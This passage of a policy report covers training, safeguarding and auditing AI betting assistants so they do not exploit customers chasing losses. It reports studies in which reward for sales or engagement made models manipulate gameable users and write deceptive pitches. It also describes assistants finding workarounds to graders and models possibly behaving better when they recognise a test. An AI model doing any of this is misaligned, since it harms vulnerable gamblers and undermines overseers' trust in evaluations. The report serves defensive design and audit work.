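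Those experiments used simulated users and small models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports similar experiments on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Larger models manipulated gameable users less when their instructions cast them as a therapist, but more when they acted as a general chatbot and had to infer from a user's tone who wanted validation. A betting assistant is closer to the general chatbot. In the conversations about harmful habits, refusals, words of caution and referrals to a professional all lowered the reward, but a customer chasing losses needs these replies.

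Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattered people too much and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites OpenAI's accounts of the episode.

Rewarding sales can also make a model less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two models with 8 billion parameters write sales pitches for electronics, let simulated shoppers choose between pairs of pitches, and fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the winners. They report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 14% rise, one model beat its original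 version in 56% of contests, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The other model gained almost no sales, but its share of deceptive pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Both increases in deception are small. Real people who saw pitches from the first model before and after training also chose the trained version 56% of the time, so the gain in persuasiveness was not confined to the simulation.

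### What a reward for bets would teach

Suppose a company rewards its assistant for revenue from bets that customers place after a chat, and in 100 chats, three of the customers are chasing losses. With the figures from the earlier free-bet example, pushing parlays earns the company an extra £1 from each of the 97 ordinary customers and £90 from each of the other three, for totals of £97 and £270. Almost three quarters of the extra revenue therefore comes from 3% of customers, and Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can learn to identify them.

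Rewarding time in the app or return visits would create a similar incentive. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), which trains models on simulated engagement, acknowledges that others could use such rewards to optimize for addictive behavior. No betting company appears to have disclosed what it rewards when training its assistant, if it does any training of its own.

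The safest choice is to leave bets, stakes, revenue and time in the app out of the reward. The company could reward accurate answers about statistics and prices, and replies that follow the standard. If it also wants to reward long-term results, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a better approach than rewarding sales. The project trained a well-being chatbot on a mixture of outcomes, so retention alone earned no reward, and the experiment would have stopped if distress or complaints had risen. A betting app could include among its outcomes whether customers stay within the limits they set.

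### From a written standard to example conversations

There appears to be no published work on training an assistant to treat at-risk customers well inside a betting app. The examples in *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* mostly involve predicting behavior and identifying problem gamblers. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* also reports no known studies of language models as dedicated harm-reduction tools in the treatment of substance use. A company would therefore have to combine methods from other fields.

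Training would start by turning the four-level standard into rules that two people would apply in the same way. "Don't encourage chasing" is too vague. A usable version might be "If the customer has said they want to win back a loss, the reply does not suggest a bet or a stake."

The next step is to write example conversations, including good and bad replies, and have gambling counselors and people in recovery correct them. The closest precedent is a chatbot for people worried about their gambling, which Flinders University in South Australia built with a gambling therapy service and a technology company. Weragoda's *Gabi* reports that the project held ten design sessions with gamblers and counselors. The team then used real case notes to write messages that hinted at suicide, and psychiatrists and nurses from outside the team rated the chatbot's replies. When a reply was inappropriate, the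 raters explained why and wrote a better one, and the team used their corrections in reinforcement learning.

In a 28-day pilot with 31 people, some participants tested the chatbot by asking how to maximize their bets. One asked it to choose a number and a color, then asked which square to bet on. The chatbot declined and said it was there only to help with gambling harm. Therapists read the conversations every weekday and followed up with two people who expressed distress, and the project recorded no critical incidents. The pilot had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone gambled less, but it shows that counselors and gamblers can help train a chatbot without enormous cost. A betting assistant's task is harder because it must answer ordinary betting questions and recognize when to stop.

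Counselors will sometimes disagree, as the treatment professionals in *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* did about which model's replies were better. Several people should therefore review each conversation, and the company should rewrite any rule they keep disagreeing about.

### Simulated customers

A few hundred written conversations can't cover everything customters might say, so the company also needs simulated conversations in which a language model plays the customer. Each simulated customer has a full story that the assistant can't see. One might ask for team news, then a parlay, then a bigger parlay after losing. The customer mentions getting back to even in the sixth message and the rent in the ninth. Because the company knows the whole story, it can check whether the assistant changed its behavior at the right message.

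Other simulated customers should send the same first five messages but later turn out to be betting £5 for fun. Without them, the assistant could score well by refusing everyone.

It is hard to train an assistant to handle customers who hold things back. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested models on customer-service tasks with simulated customers who left out some information. The completion rate of a model with 4 billion parameters was 11 to 13 percentage points lower than when customers answered fully, and training it on reticent customers did not reliably make up the loss. On one set of tasks, warning the model that answers might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often but hardly changed its success rate. An assistant that waits for customers to explain themselves will therefore miss a lot, so the training simulation should also give it account data, such as four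 deposits in an hour.

Simulated customers may also differ from real ones in ways that nobody notices. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains models to play users, has not tested whether the results carry over to real people. It warns that simulators from different makers may share biases, and that a higher reward doesn't guarantee a benefit to users, particularly in persuasion tasks. Counselors should read a sample of the simulated conversations and reject those in which the customer sounds nothing like their clients.

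The simulated customers should write in every language that the app's real customers use, because a model can be much less safe in some languages than in others. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, found that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 14% of dangerous requests in Italian and 95% in Swahili.

### Graders

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply, and training produces too many replies for people to read. Ordinary code can check whether a reply contains odds, a stake or a link to the bet slip. A language model can grade what code can't, such as false urgency or going along with a customer's plan to win back losses.

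The company has to check such a grader against people. Eshuijs and colleagues compared theirs with three human raters on 150 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the grader's agreement with the humans was 0.79, and the humans' agreement with one another was 0.81. However, the grader rated the replies about harmful habits as less harmful than the humans did. If a betting company's grader also underrates harm, the company should set a stricter cutoff than the counselors use.

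Existing tools for spotting problem gambling in text are useful but incomplete. Smith, Peters and Reiter (2024), in *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, trained a classifier on posts from a German gambling forum. When it flagged a post, it was right 95% of the time, but its combined accuracy score of 0.71 implies that it found about 57% of the posts with signs of a problem. If a company relied on this classifier alone to reward the assistant in training, the assistant could miss about two in five disclosures without losing any reward.

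Assistants can also find ways around a grader, as the booking assistant did. A grader that checks only for explicit tips might teach the assistant to mention that most customers are backing the home team tonight. Counselors should therefore keep reading high-scoring replies during training and add rules when they find new workarounds.

### A penalty or a limit

Some companies will insist on keeping revenue in the reward. The simplest protection is to subtract a penalty for harm:

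reward = revenue − weight × harm

Suppose harm is 1 if the assistant suggests a parlay to a customer who has said they are chasing losses, and 0 otherwise, and that the company sets the weight at £50. If the assistant declines, the customer doesn't bet and the reward is zero. If it suggests a parlay, the reward depends on how much the customer goes on to stake:

| What the customer does | Revenue | Reward for suggesting the parlay |
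|---|---|---|
| Places one £32.50 parlay | £5.47 | −£44.53 |
| Chases with £600 at a 15% margin | £90 | +£40 |
| Chases with £2,000 at a 15% margin | £300 | +£250 |

The penalty protects only the customer who would lose least. For the other two, the assistant gets more reward by breaking the rule, because the revenue outweighs the penalty.

A much larger weight causes a different problem. Suppose it is £1,000 and the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless suggestions as forbidden. Each harmless suggestion then costs £10 on average in mistaken penalties and earns £1, so the assistant learns never to suggest a bet to anyone. *SafeDojo* (2026), a robotics paper, makes the same general objection that fixed penalties leave the balance between reward and safety dependent on a hand-picked weight.

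The alternative is a limit. The company sets a maximum rate of forbidden replies, and the software maximizes revenue while keeping the rate below it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this idea to chatbots, training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. In Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues' *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the software counts how often the model breaks each rule and adjusts the weights as training goes on. A simple version of the adjustment is:

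new weight = old weight + step × (actual rate − maximum rate)

The weight never falls below zero. Suppose the maximum is 0.1%, the step is £1,000 and the assistant gives forbidden replies in 4% of chats. The weight then rises by £39 a round, from £50 to £89 and then £128. At £128, suggesting parlays to the customer who would chase with £600 no longer pays. If forbidden replies to the customers worth £300 still occur in 1% of chats, the weight keeps rising by £9 a round and passes £300 after another 20 rounds, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance.

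Girgis and colleagues' training method scores each reply relative to others written for the same message. They also found that if the software adds revenue and penalties together before making that comparison, changing the weight on one rule changes how much all the others count. Comparing replies separately on revenue and on each rule, then combining the results, kept the model closer to its limits. They tested this on a simple grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, not on chatbots.

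A limit on the average rate of forbidden replies can still leave the most vulnerable customers unprotected. In the earlier example of an app with 100,000 customers, messages from 79 of them a month triggered the strong level. If every customer has one chat a month, a 0.1% limit allows 100 forbidden replies, so the assistant could suggest a parlay to all 79 without exceeding the limit. The company should calculate the rate only among customers with strong signs of a gambling problem.

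Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a related fault, "safety compensation", in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a very cautious reply scores −10 for harm and an unsafe one scores +5, the average is −2.5, which passes a limit of zero. A model can therefore pass while being needlessly restrictive with some users and unsafe with others. They count every negative score as zero, which raises the average to +2.5, so the model fails. Scoring each reply as 1 if it violates the rule and 0 if it doesn't, as Girgis and colleagues do, also stops extra caution from offsetting unsafe replies.

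Even if a limit is well designed, the trained model may exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the model will stay within its limit.

### Long conversations and later fine-tuning

A model that behaves well after training may behave worse as a conversation goes on. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. The CNET test that Tulane University summarized suggests this also happens in betting chats. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research that found context from earlier interactions often makes models more sycophantic.

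Some providers also save space by automatically summarizing the older parts of a chat, a technique called compaction (Straight Arrow News, *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*). A summary that records "discussed weekend results and recent losses" leaves out the customer's mention of rent money.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, found mixed results when it followed users of GPT-4.1 for four weeks. The model asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, but it also became more likely to set boundaries or refer some of them to outside help. Training should therefore include simulated chats of 50 or 100 messages, some with the disclosure near the beginning, and the grader should score the last reply as strictly as the first.

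Later fine-tuning can undo a model provider's safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues trained two models that had never had safety training, and both became about as manipulative as the smallest chatbots they tested, while safety-trained models of similar size showed little or no manipulation. They also argue that safety training protects a model better when the model learns only from its own replies, because it rarely writes harmful ones. Fine-tuning on conversations selected by someone else can bypass this protection. El and Zou made their models more deceptive with only one pass through data on about 1,000 products.

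A betting company's own record of chats that ended in a bet is therefore the most dangerous data it could train on, because the most successful examples would include customers who were chasing losses. Fine-tuning on the corrected conversations is much safer, but the company should still retest the model afterward. It has to use betting conversations for this, since standard benchmarks often missed the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

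### Controls outside the model

Training can't guarantee that an assistant will follow its rules, so ordinary software should enforce the most important ones. An assistant adds a parlay to the bet slip, applies a free bet or raises a limit by sending a request to the company's systems. The code that receives the request can look up the customer's level and refuse, whatever the model writes. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared the two approaches on simulated machines, including a small drone. A hard override in code allowed no violations by design, while a system that learned from an adjustable penalty broke the rule up to 35% of the time. Conversations are much more complicated than these machines, but a block on free bets for flagged accounts is simple enough to enforce in code.

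Such code controls what the assistant does but not what it says, so an assistant that can't touch the bet slip can still name four teams for the customer to enter by hand. Once a customer shows strong signs of problem gambling, the company can reduce this risk by removing the function that generates bet suggestions, while keeping the ones that look up odds, make withdrawals and carry out self-exclusion. A filter can also check each reply before the customer sees it, though it will make the same kinds of mistakes as a grader.

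The assistant should never see a customer's uplift score, churn score or VIP status. It doesn't need them to answer questions, and it could use any of them to choose whom to push to bet. Hiding them is not enough if training still rewards bets, because a model can learn to recognize susceptible people from the conversation. The assistant does need the customer's current level, limits and losses. Code should add the level to its instructions with every message, so that the assistant still has it in a long chat or after a bad summary.

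The last control is over the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company writes and the customer doesn't see. Marketing staff should not be able to edit it, and it should contain no sales targets, no request to create urgency and no ban on mentioning help. The role it gives the assistant may matter too. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments, larger models tended to manipulate more, but this tendency disappeared when the model was told it was a therapist. Nobody has tested whether "customer service assistant" is safer than "betting expert", but it is an easy change to make. The company should also keep a dated copy of every version, so that an investigator can see which instructions the assistant had when a customer placed a bet.

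## How to audit offers, bet suggestions and the assistant

A betting company can train its assistant well and still send free bets to people who are chasing losses, because separate systems usually control the offers, the bet rankings and the chat. Someone outside the company has to check what customers actually receive. Three kinds of audit would cover most of it:

| Audit | Who does it | Access needed | What counts as failure |
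|---|---|---|---|
| Records | The regulator, or an auditor it appoints | Account histories, risk flags, and logs of every offer, message and suggested bet | Any offer after a strong flag, or more offers than similar unflagged customers get after a weak one |
| Paired accounts | A regulator, researchers or a consumer group | Accounts on the live app, or on a copy of it | The account showing signs of risk gets more offers, bigger offers or higher-margin suggestions |
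| Conversations | A testing lab working with gambling counselors | The assistant as customers use it, with its instructions and account data | A suggested bet after the customer has said they are chasing losses, or any other breach of the standard |

### Comparing records

Records are the strongest evidence because they cover every customer. For each flagged customer, the auditor finds an unflagged one of similar age, stakes, losses and time with the company. The auditor then counts the offers each received in the four weeks before the flag and the four weeks after, and calculates:

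offer ratio = offers per flagged customer ÷ offers per matched unflagged customer

Here are invented results for 1,000 pairs:

| | Four weeks before the flag | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Offers per flagged customer | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Offers per matched customer | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Offer ratio | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The company halved offers to flagged customers but still sent them 3,000 in four weeks. If the flags were strong indicators of harm, British rules would allow almost none of these. Before the flag, the ratio was 1.5 even though the matched customers staked and lost about as much, so the marketing software was probably responding to something else, such as repeated deposits.

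The auditor should break the offers down by day and channel, because an average of three could mean that the block takes two weeks to start, or that it stops emails but not in-app offers. Calculating the same ratio for the value of offers and the margin on suggested bets would reveal a company that stopped the free bets but filled the first screen with parlays.

Matching is imperfect because flagged customers differ from the others in whatever set off the flag. If a model sets the flags, the auditor can also compare customers just above the cutoff with those just below it. For example, if the cutoff is a 20% risk score, customers who score 19% and 21% are nearly alike, but those at 21% should get far fewer offers. If they don't, the flag has no effect on marketing.

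Finally, the auditor should check what triggers each offer. *Consent banners, dark patterns, and GDPR infringements in online gambling* (McGarrigle, Torrance and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation that found a gambling company held 186 attributes on one customer, including a "win-back" value of £1,190, its estimate of what the customer would lose after returning. The paper also reports that in the Sky Betting case, a company representative acknowledged treating the customer's early-morning gambling both as a sign of harm and as a cue for inducements. An auditor with the inputs to both the harm model and the marketing model could find such overlaps in an afternoon. The paper also quotes 2020 advice from Optimove, a marketing software firm, on using promotions to "discourage withdrawals". The auditor should therefore list every offer sent within a day of a withdrawal, a large loss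 or the end of a time-out.

### Paired accounts

Outsiders can test an app without access to its records by opening two accounts that differ in one respect. The National Consumers League (NCL), an American advocacy group, did this with FanDuel, DraftKings and BetMGM for *Pushing Addiction* (2025). Its staff opened accounts with all three companies on two iPhones, then placed twelve $12.50 bets on one phone and left the apps unused on the other.

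Over four weeks, the betting phone received 93 notifications and the idle phone received 15. About 15% of all notifications promoted parlays, although the tester had placed only single bets. Notifications to the betting phone stayed frequent after the tester stopped betting. When the tester withdrew the balance, FanDuel offered to match a new deposit.

This is good evidence that the apps market more to people who bet, but it doesn't show how they treat people at risk, because the tester bet small, steady amounts. The test also used only one pair of phones. Pearson bet like a problem gambler for ten weeks, but he had no second account to show whether a calmer customer with the same stakes would also have received a VIP invitation.

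A better test would use pairs of accounts that each stake £500 a week on the same bets, so that they win and lose the same amounts. One account deposits £500 every Monday, while the other deposits £50 ten times a week, mostly late at night, and cancels two withdrawals. A coin toss decides which account shows these signs of risk. The testers record every offer, message, suggested bet and protective contact that each account gets.

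Suppose an audit uses 20 pairs of accounts, and the account showing signs of risk gets more offers in 15 pairs and fewer in 5. If the signs made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 4% of the time, so the result would be fairly convincing. Running the 40 accounts for four weeks means staking £80,000, with an average loss of £3,600 at a 4.5% margin.

Identity is the harder problem because betting companies verify their customers. Testers need volunteers, who should have no history of gambling problems, or legal permission to use false names. A Polish draft law would let the consumer protection authority, UOKiK, make test purchases under false identities, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland's consumer watchdog to get new powers* (2026). Malta's gambling regulator has used mystery shoppers to find gaps in self-exclusion between brands.

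A regulator could also require a company to supply a working copy of its systems. Auditors could then test thousands of pairs of simulated accounts without real money, where the accounts in each pair differ in only one sign of problem gambling. They would still need a few live pairs to check that the copy behaves like the real app.

### Checking the screens

Anyone who opens the app can see some of its faults, including dark patterns, which are interface features that steer people against their own interests. *Dark patterns in online gambling* (McGarrigle, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 articles and listed the kinds they describe, including hidden limit-setting tools, high default limits, minimum balances for withdrawals, extra steps to close an account and urgent prompts to bet.

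A simple measure is the click ratio, the number of steps needed to leave divided by the number needed to join. *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges* cites a gambling-like investment app where deleting an account took nine clicks and creating one took five, a ratio of 1.8. Auditors can also compare withdrawing money with depositing it, and lowering a limit with raising one. A ratio above 1 should count as a failure unless the company can justify the extra steps. The ratio can miss some obstacles, such as a long phone call after a single click to close an account.

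Researchers can run this kind of audit on a large scale without the companies' cooperation. Between April and June 2025, McGarrigle, Torrance and colleagues checked the cookie banners of all 624 active casino and betting sites licensed in Britain, using an ordinary browser and its record of network traffic. They found a dark pattern on 86% of the sites, and 67% sent identifying data to outside firms before the visitor agreed to anything. In an experiment with 615 people, the most common banner design made people more likely to accept tracking and led to choices that matched their stated preferences less well. The researchers found no link between people's choices and the severity of their gambling harm, so the banners seem to affect everyone.

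Poland has gone furthest in automating such checks. UOKiK (2026) describes an AI tool it built to find dark patterns. Staff studied more than 300 websites, mostly online shops, and extracted the code behind manipulative features on 100 of them. They tried OpenAI's GPT-4 on the task, then developed a tool that examines both page layout and source code.

In August 2026 UOKiK said it was using a purpose-built AI tool in a review of seven betting companies' sites, apps and messages. According to Rzeczpospolita's *UOKiK ma dość. Bierze się za fuksiarza, Fortunę i STS* (2026), the review also checks whether closing or suspending an account involves more formalities than starting to play again. Five of the companies face separate proceedings over contract terms and could be fined up to 10% of turnover, Tupikova (2026) reports in *Poland's Consumer Watchdog Is Using AI to Hunt Dark Patterns*. When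 the review became public, UOKiK had not found that any company broke the law.

UOKiK has published no accuracy figures for the tool and trained it mainly on shops. A countdown timer looks much the same in a shop and a betting app, but a screenshot can't show that a free bet went only to people who had just lost. To detect that, UOKiK would have to run the tool on paired accounts with different histories.

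Finding a pattern does not prove a violation. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (Rossi and Parkin, 2026), an interview study, concludes that detection tools must link their findings to specific legal violations and be transparent enough for an investigation. In SBC News' *Polish bookmakers face probe on consumer fairness* (2026), Justyna Grusza-Głębicka warns that Poland has never set clear standards for online betting platforms, which could undermine the consumer fairness review.

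### Testing the assistant in conversation

In a scripted test, the simulated customer sends the same messages every time, so a lab can compare two versions of an assistant exactly. But if the assistant asks a question the script doesn't answer, the conversation soon stops making sense. In an adaptive test, a language model plays the customer, as in training. A lab can combine the two by fixing what the customer reveals at certain points, such as mentioning a loan in message six, and letting the model improvise the rest.

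The largest test of this kind is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a set of 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns with ten general-purpose models. Fixing some of the customer's moves in advance made repeated conversations more consistent, reducing the share of paired runs that differed in whether they covered their planned points from 18.9% to 6.1%.

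The models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of the tests for good behavior, but avoided harmful behavior in only 53.1% of the tests for it. The second figure ranged from 30% to 68% between models, so a betting company has reason to compare models before choosing one. One of the worst results was for encouraging users to keep talking, which the models avoided only 1.7% of the time. This is a mild fault in a general chatbot but a more serious one in a betting app, where a longer chat gives the company more chances to sell a bet.

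The lab must grade every reply in a conversation. When a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a job offer, the model began with balanced questions, told the user to "turn down this offer" when pressed, and then returned to discussing trade-offs. A grader that read only the last reply would have passed it. Similarly, a betting assistant might refuse a parlay twice, build it on the third request and finish with a helpline number.

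An older benchmark, *DarkBench* (2025), tests for manipulative chatbot text, such as favoring the company's own products or changing the meaning of a user's request. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), it found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. It excludes false scarcity on the grounds that language models seldom create it. But betting odds really do change by the minute, so "be quick, these odds won't last" is one of the first things a lab should look for in a betting assistant.

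*AI Watchdog* also cites simulations of more than 157,000 turns that found systematic safety failures related to addiction, depression and suicide. These benchmarks can help with designing tests and choosing a model, but they can't certify a betting assistant. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested models through their programming interfaces, without the instructions, account data and filters of a finished product, and they caution that stress tests don't measure how often faults occur in ordinary use.

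### Checking the graders

As in training, a model has to grade most of the conversations, and people have to check its verdicts. In ImpactBench, the model grader agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.667. When it graded a sample of conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them.

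The experts often disagreed, with pairs agreeing between 44% and 73% of the time on the four criteria that several of them scored. An audit should therefore base its pass mark on concrete questions, such as "Did the reply name a bet after the customer mentioned borrowing?", and leave tone to counselors.

The grader's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a lab runs 3,000 conversations, and the assistant fails in 30 of them. If the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations, it will flag 83 conversations, of which 24 are real failures. Counselors can read all 83. The six missed failures are harder to find, because a random sample of 300 conversations that the grader passed would include none of them about half the time. A better check is to mix in 100 conversations that counselors have already marked as failures and count how many the grader catches.

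### What a clean result proves

An assistant that passes every test may still fail some customers. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of a clean run of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, 300 clean conversations therefore can't rule out a true rate of nearly 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of conversations:

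| Conversations with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If all the test customers are chasing losses, the rate applies only to customers who are chasing losses, not to everyone asking for team news. In the earlier example of an app with 100,000 customers, 79 chats a month triggered the strong level, so a 1% failure rate would mean nine or ten failures a year. Across an industry with millions of customers, there would be many more. Counselors at the example app could read all 79 chats every month, plus a random sample of the others to look for disclosures that the software missed.

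The table also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the conversations are independent. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, finding none in 300 conversations is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2%. Repeating stories can raise this limit much more. If the 300 conversations are ten runs each of 30 stories, and the story largely determines whether the assistant fails, the lab has effectively run about 30 tests. Finding no failures would then be consistent with failures in up to 9.5% of stories. Labs should report the number of different stories as well as the number of conversations.

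### How audits fail

The easiest way for a company to pass a records audit is to flag hardly anyone. If the company in the earlier example raised its cutoff to flag 500 customers instead of 11,800, then blocked every offer to those 500, it would pass perfectly while most customers with a gambling problem kept getting free bets. The regulator can fix this by scoring every company's accounts with one method, as France's regulator already does.

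Language models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, perhaps better than usual. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to hide the signs of testing but couldn't determine how much the models noticed them. Labs can make this less likely by starting simulated chats with real customers' opening messages, stripped of personal details, and giving the accounts realistic histories. They should compare the results with the real chats that counselors read. If the assistant fails 0.1% of simulated customers and 2% of real ones, the regulator should rely on the 2% figure. Testers on the live app should use ordinary phones and home connections, since a company's software could also learn to spot an auditor's accounts.

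An approval also goes out of date quickly, because a model provider can replace the underlying model and a betting company can edit the instructions, the ranking target or the risk cutoff in an afternoon. The company should rerun the tests before releasing a new version, and the regulator should retest without warning. Some of the test stories must stay secret and change regularly, or the company can train its assistant to pass them.

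Many regulators are poorly prepared for this work. The UNLV International Gaming Institute surveyed 113 gambling regulators' executives and staff for its 2026 report and found that they lacked confidence in their ability to assess companies' AI and doubted that the industry could regulate itself. Hiring outside auditors would help, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, so the regulator should choose the auditor and charge the company.

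The last weakness is that a regulator may keep the results to itself, as Massachusetts has promised to do with the answers to its AI questions. Customers then can't use the results to choose a safer app, and researchers can't check the method.

### Outcome measures and who could demand them

A company can pass every procedural check without its customers losing any less. Regulators should therefore also publish, for each company, measures of what happens to people:

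| Measure | What it would show | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from flagged customers, with the share of customers flagged | How far the company depends on people at risk | Flagging fewer people |
| Share of revenue from customers scoring 8 or more on the PGSI in a random survey | The same, without relying on the company's flags | Choosing who gets the survey |
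| Share of self-excluded customers who got an offer in the week before excluding themselves | Whether marketing reaches people in crisis | Moving offers to a channel nobody counts |
| Change in flagged customers' losses over 90 days, compared with matched customers | Whether the company's response works | Flagging people whose spending is about to fall anyway |
| Share of chats with strong signs in which the customer bets within 24 hours | Whether the assistant helps people stop | Failing to record the signs |

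The share of revenue from flagged customers is the simplest measure, but it is misleading on its own. Suppose one company flags 3% of its customers, who supply 20% of its revenue, and another flags 0.5%, who supply 6%. The second company's revenue share is lower, but it is 12 times the flagged customers' share of the customer base, compared with 6.7 times at the first, which suggests that the second company flags only the most extreme cases. Publishing both percentages lets auditors see this.

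The PGSI survey avoids the problem but needs many respondents. If 3% of customers have a gambling problem, a company must survey about 3,300 people to find 100 who do, and a few people with very large losses could still change the result. A regulator should run the survey itself and pool several years of answers.

Gambling regulators are best placed to demand these figures because they can make reporting a condition of the license. Britain's Gambling Commission recommends giving customers questionnaires and could require it. Massachusetts already makes companies report every six months on trends in customers' gambling, so it could add these figures to that report instead of relying on voluntary answers. France's regulator has published a revenue share for its whole market.

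In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could compare how the same company treats customers in New Jersey, where the triggers are mandatory, and in states that don't require companies to look for harm. A single investigation could cover both because the agency's powers don't depend on a state gambling license. NCL, in *Advertising sports betting with smartphone notifications*, notes that the agency has broad authority to investigate market practices and prohibit unfair ones, and argues that aggressive betting notifications may be unfair.
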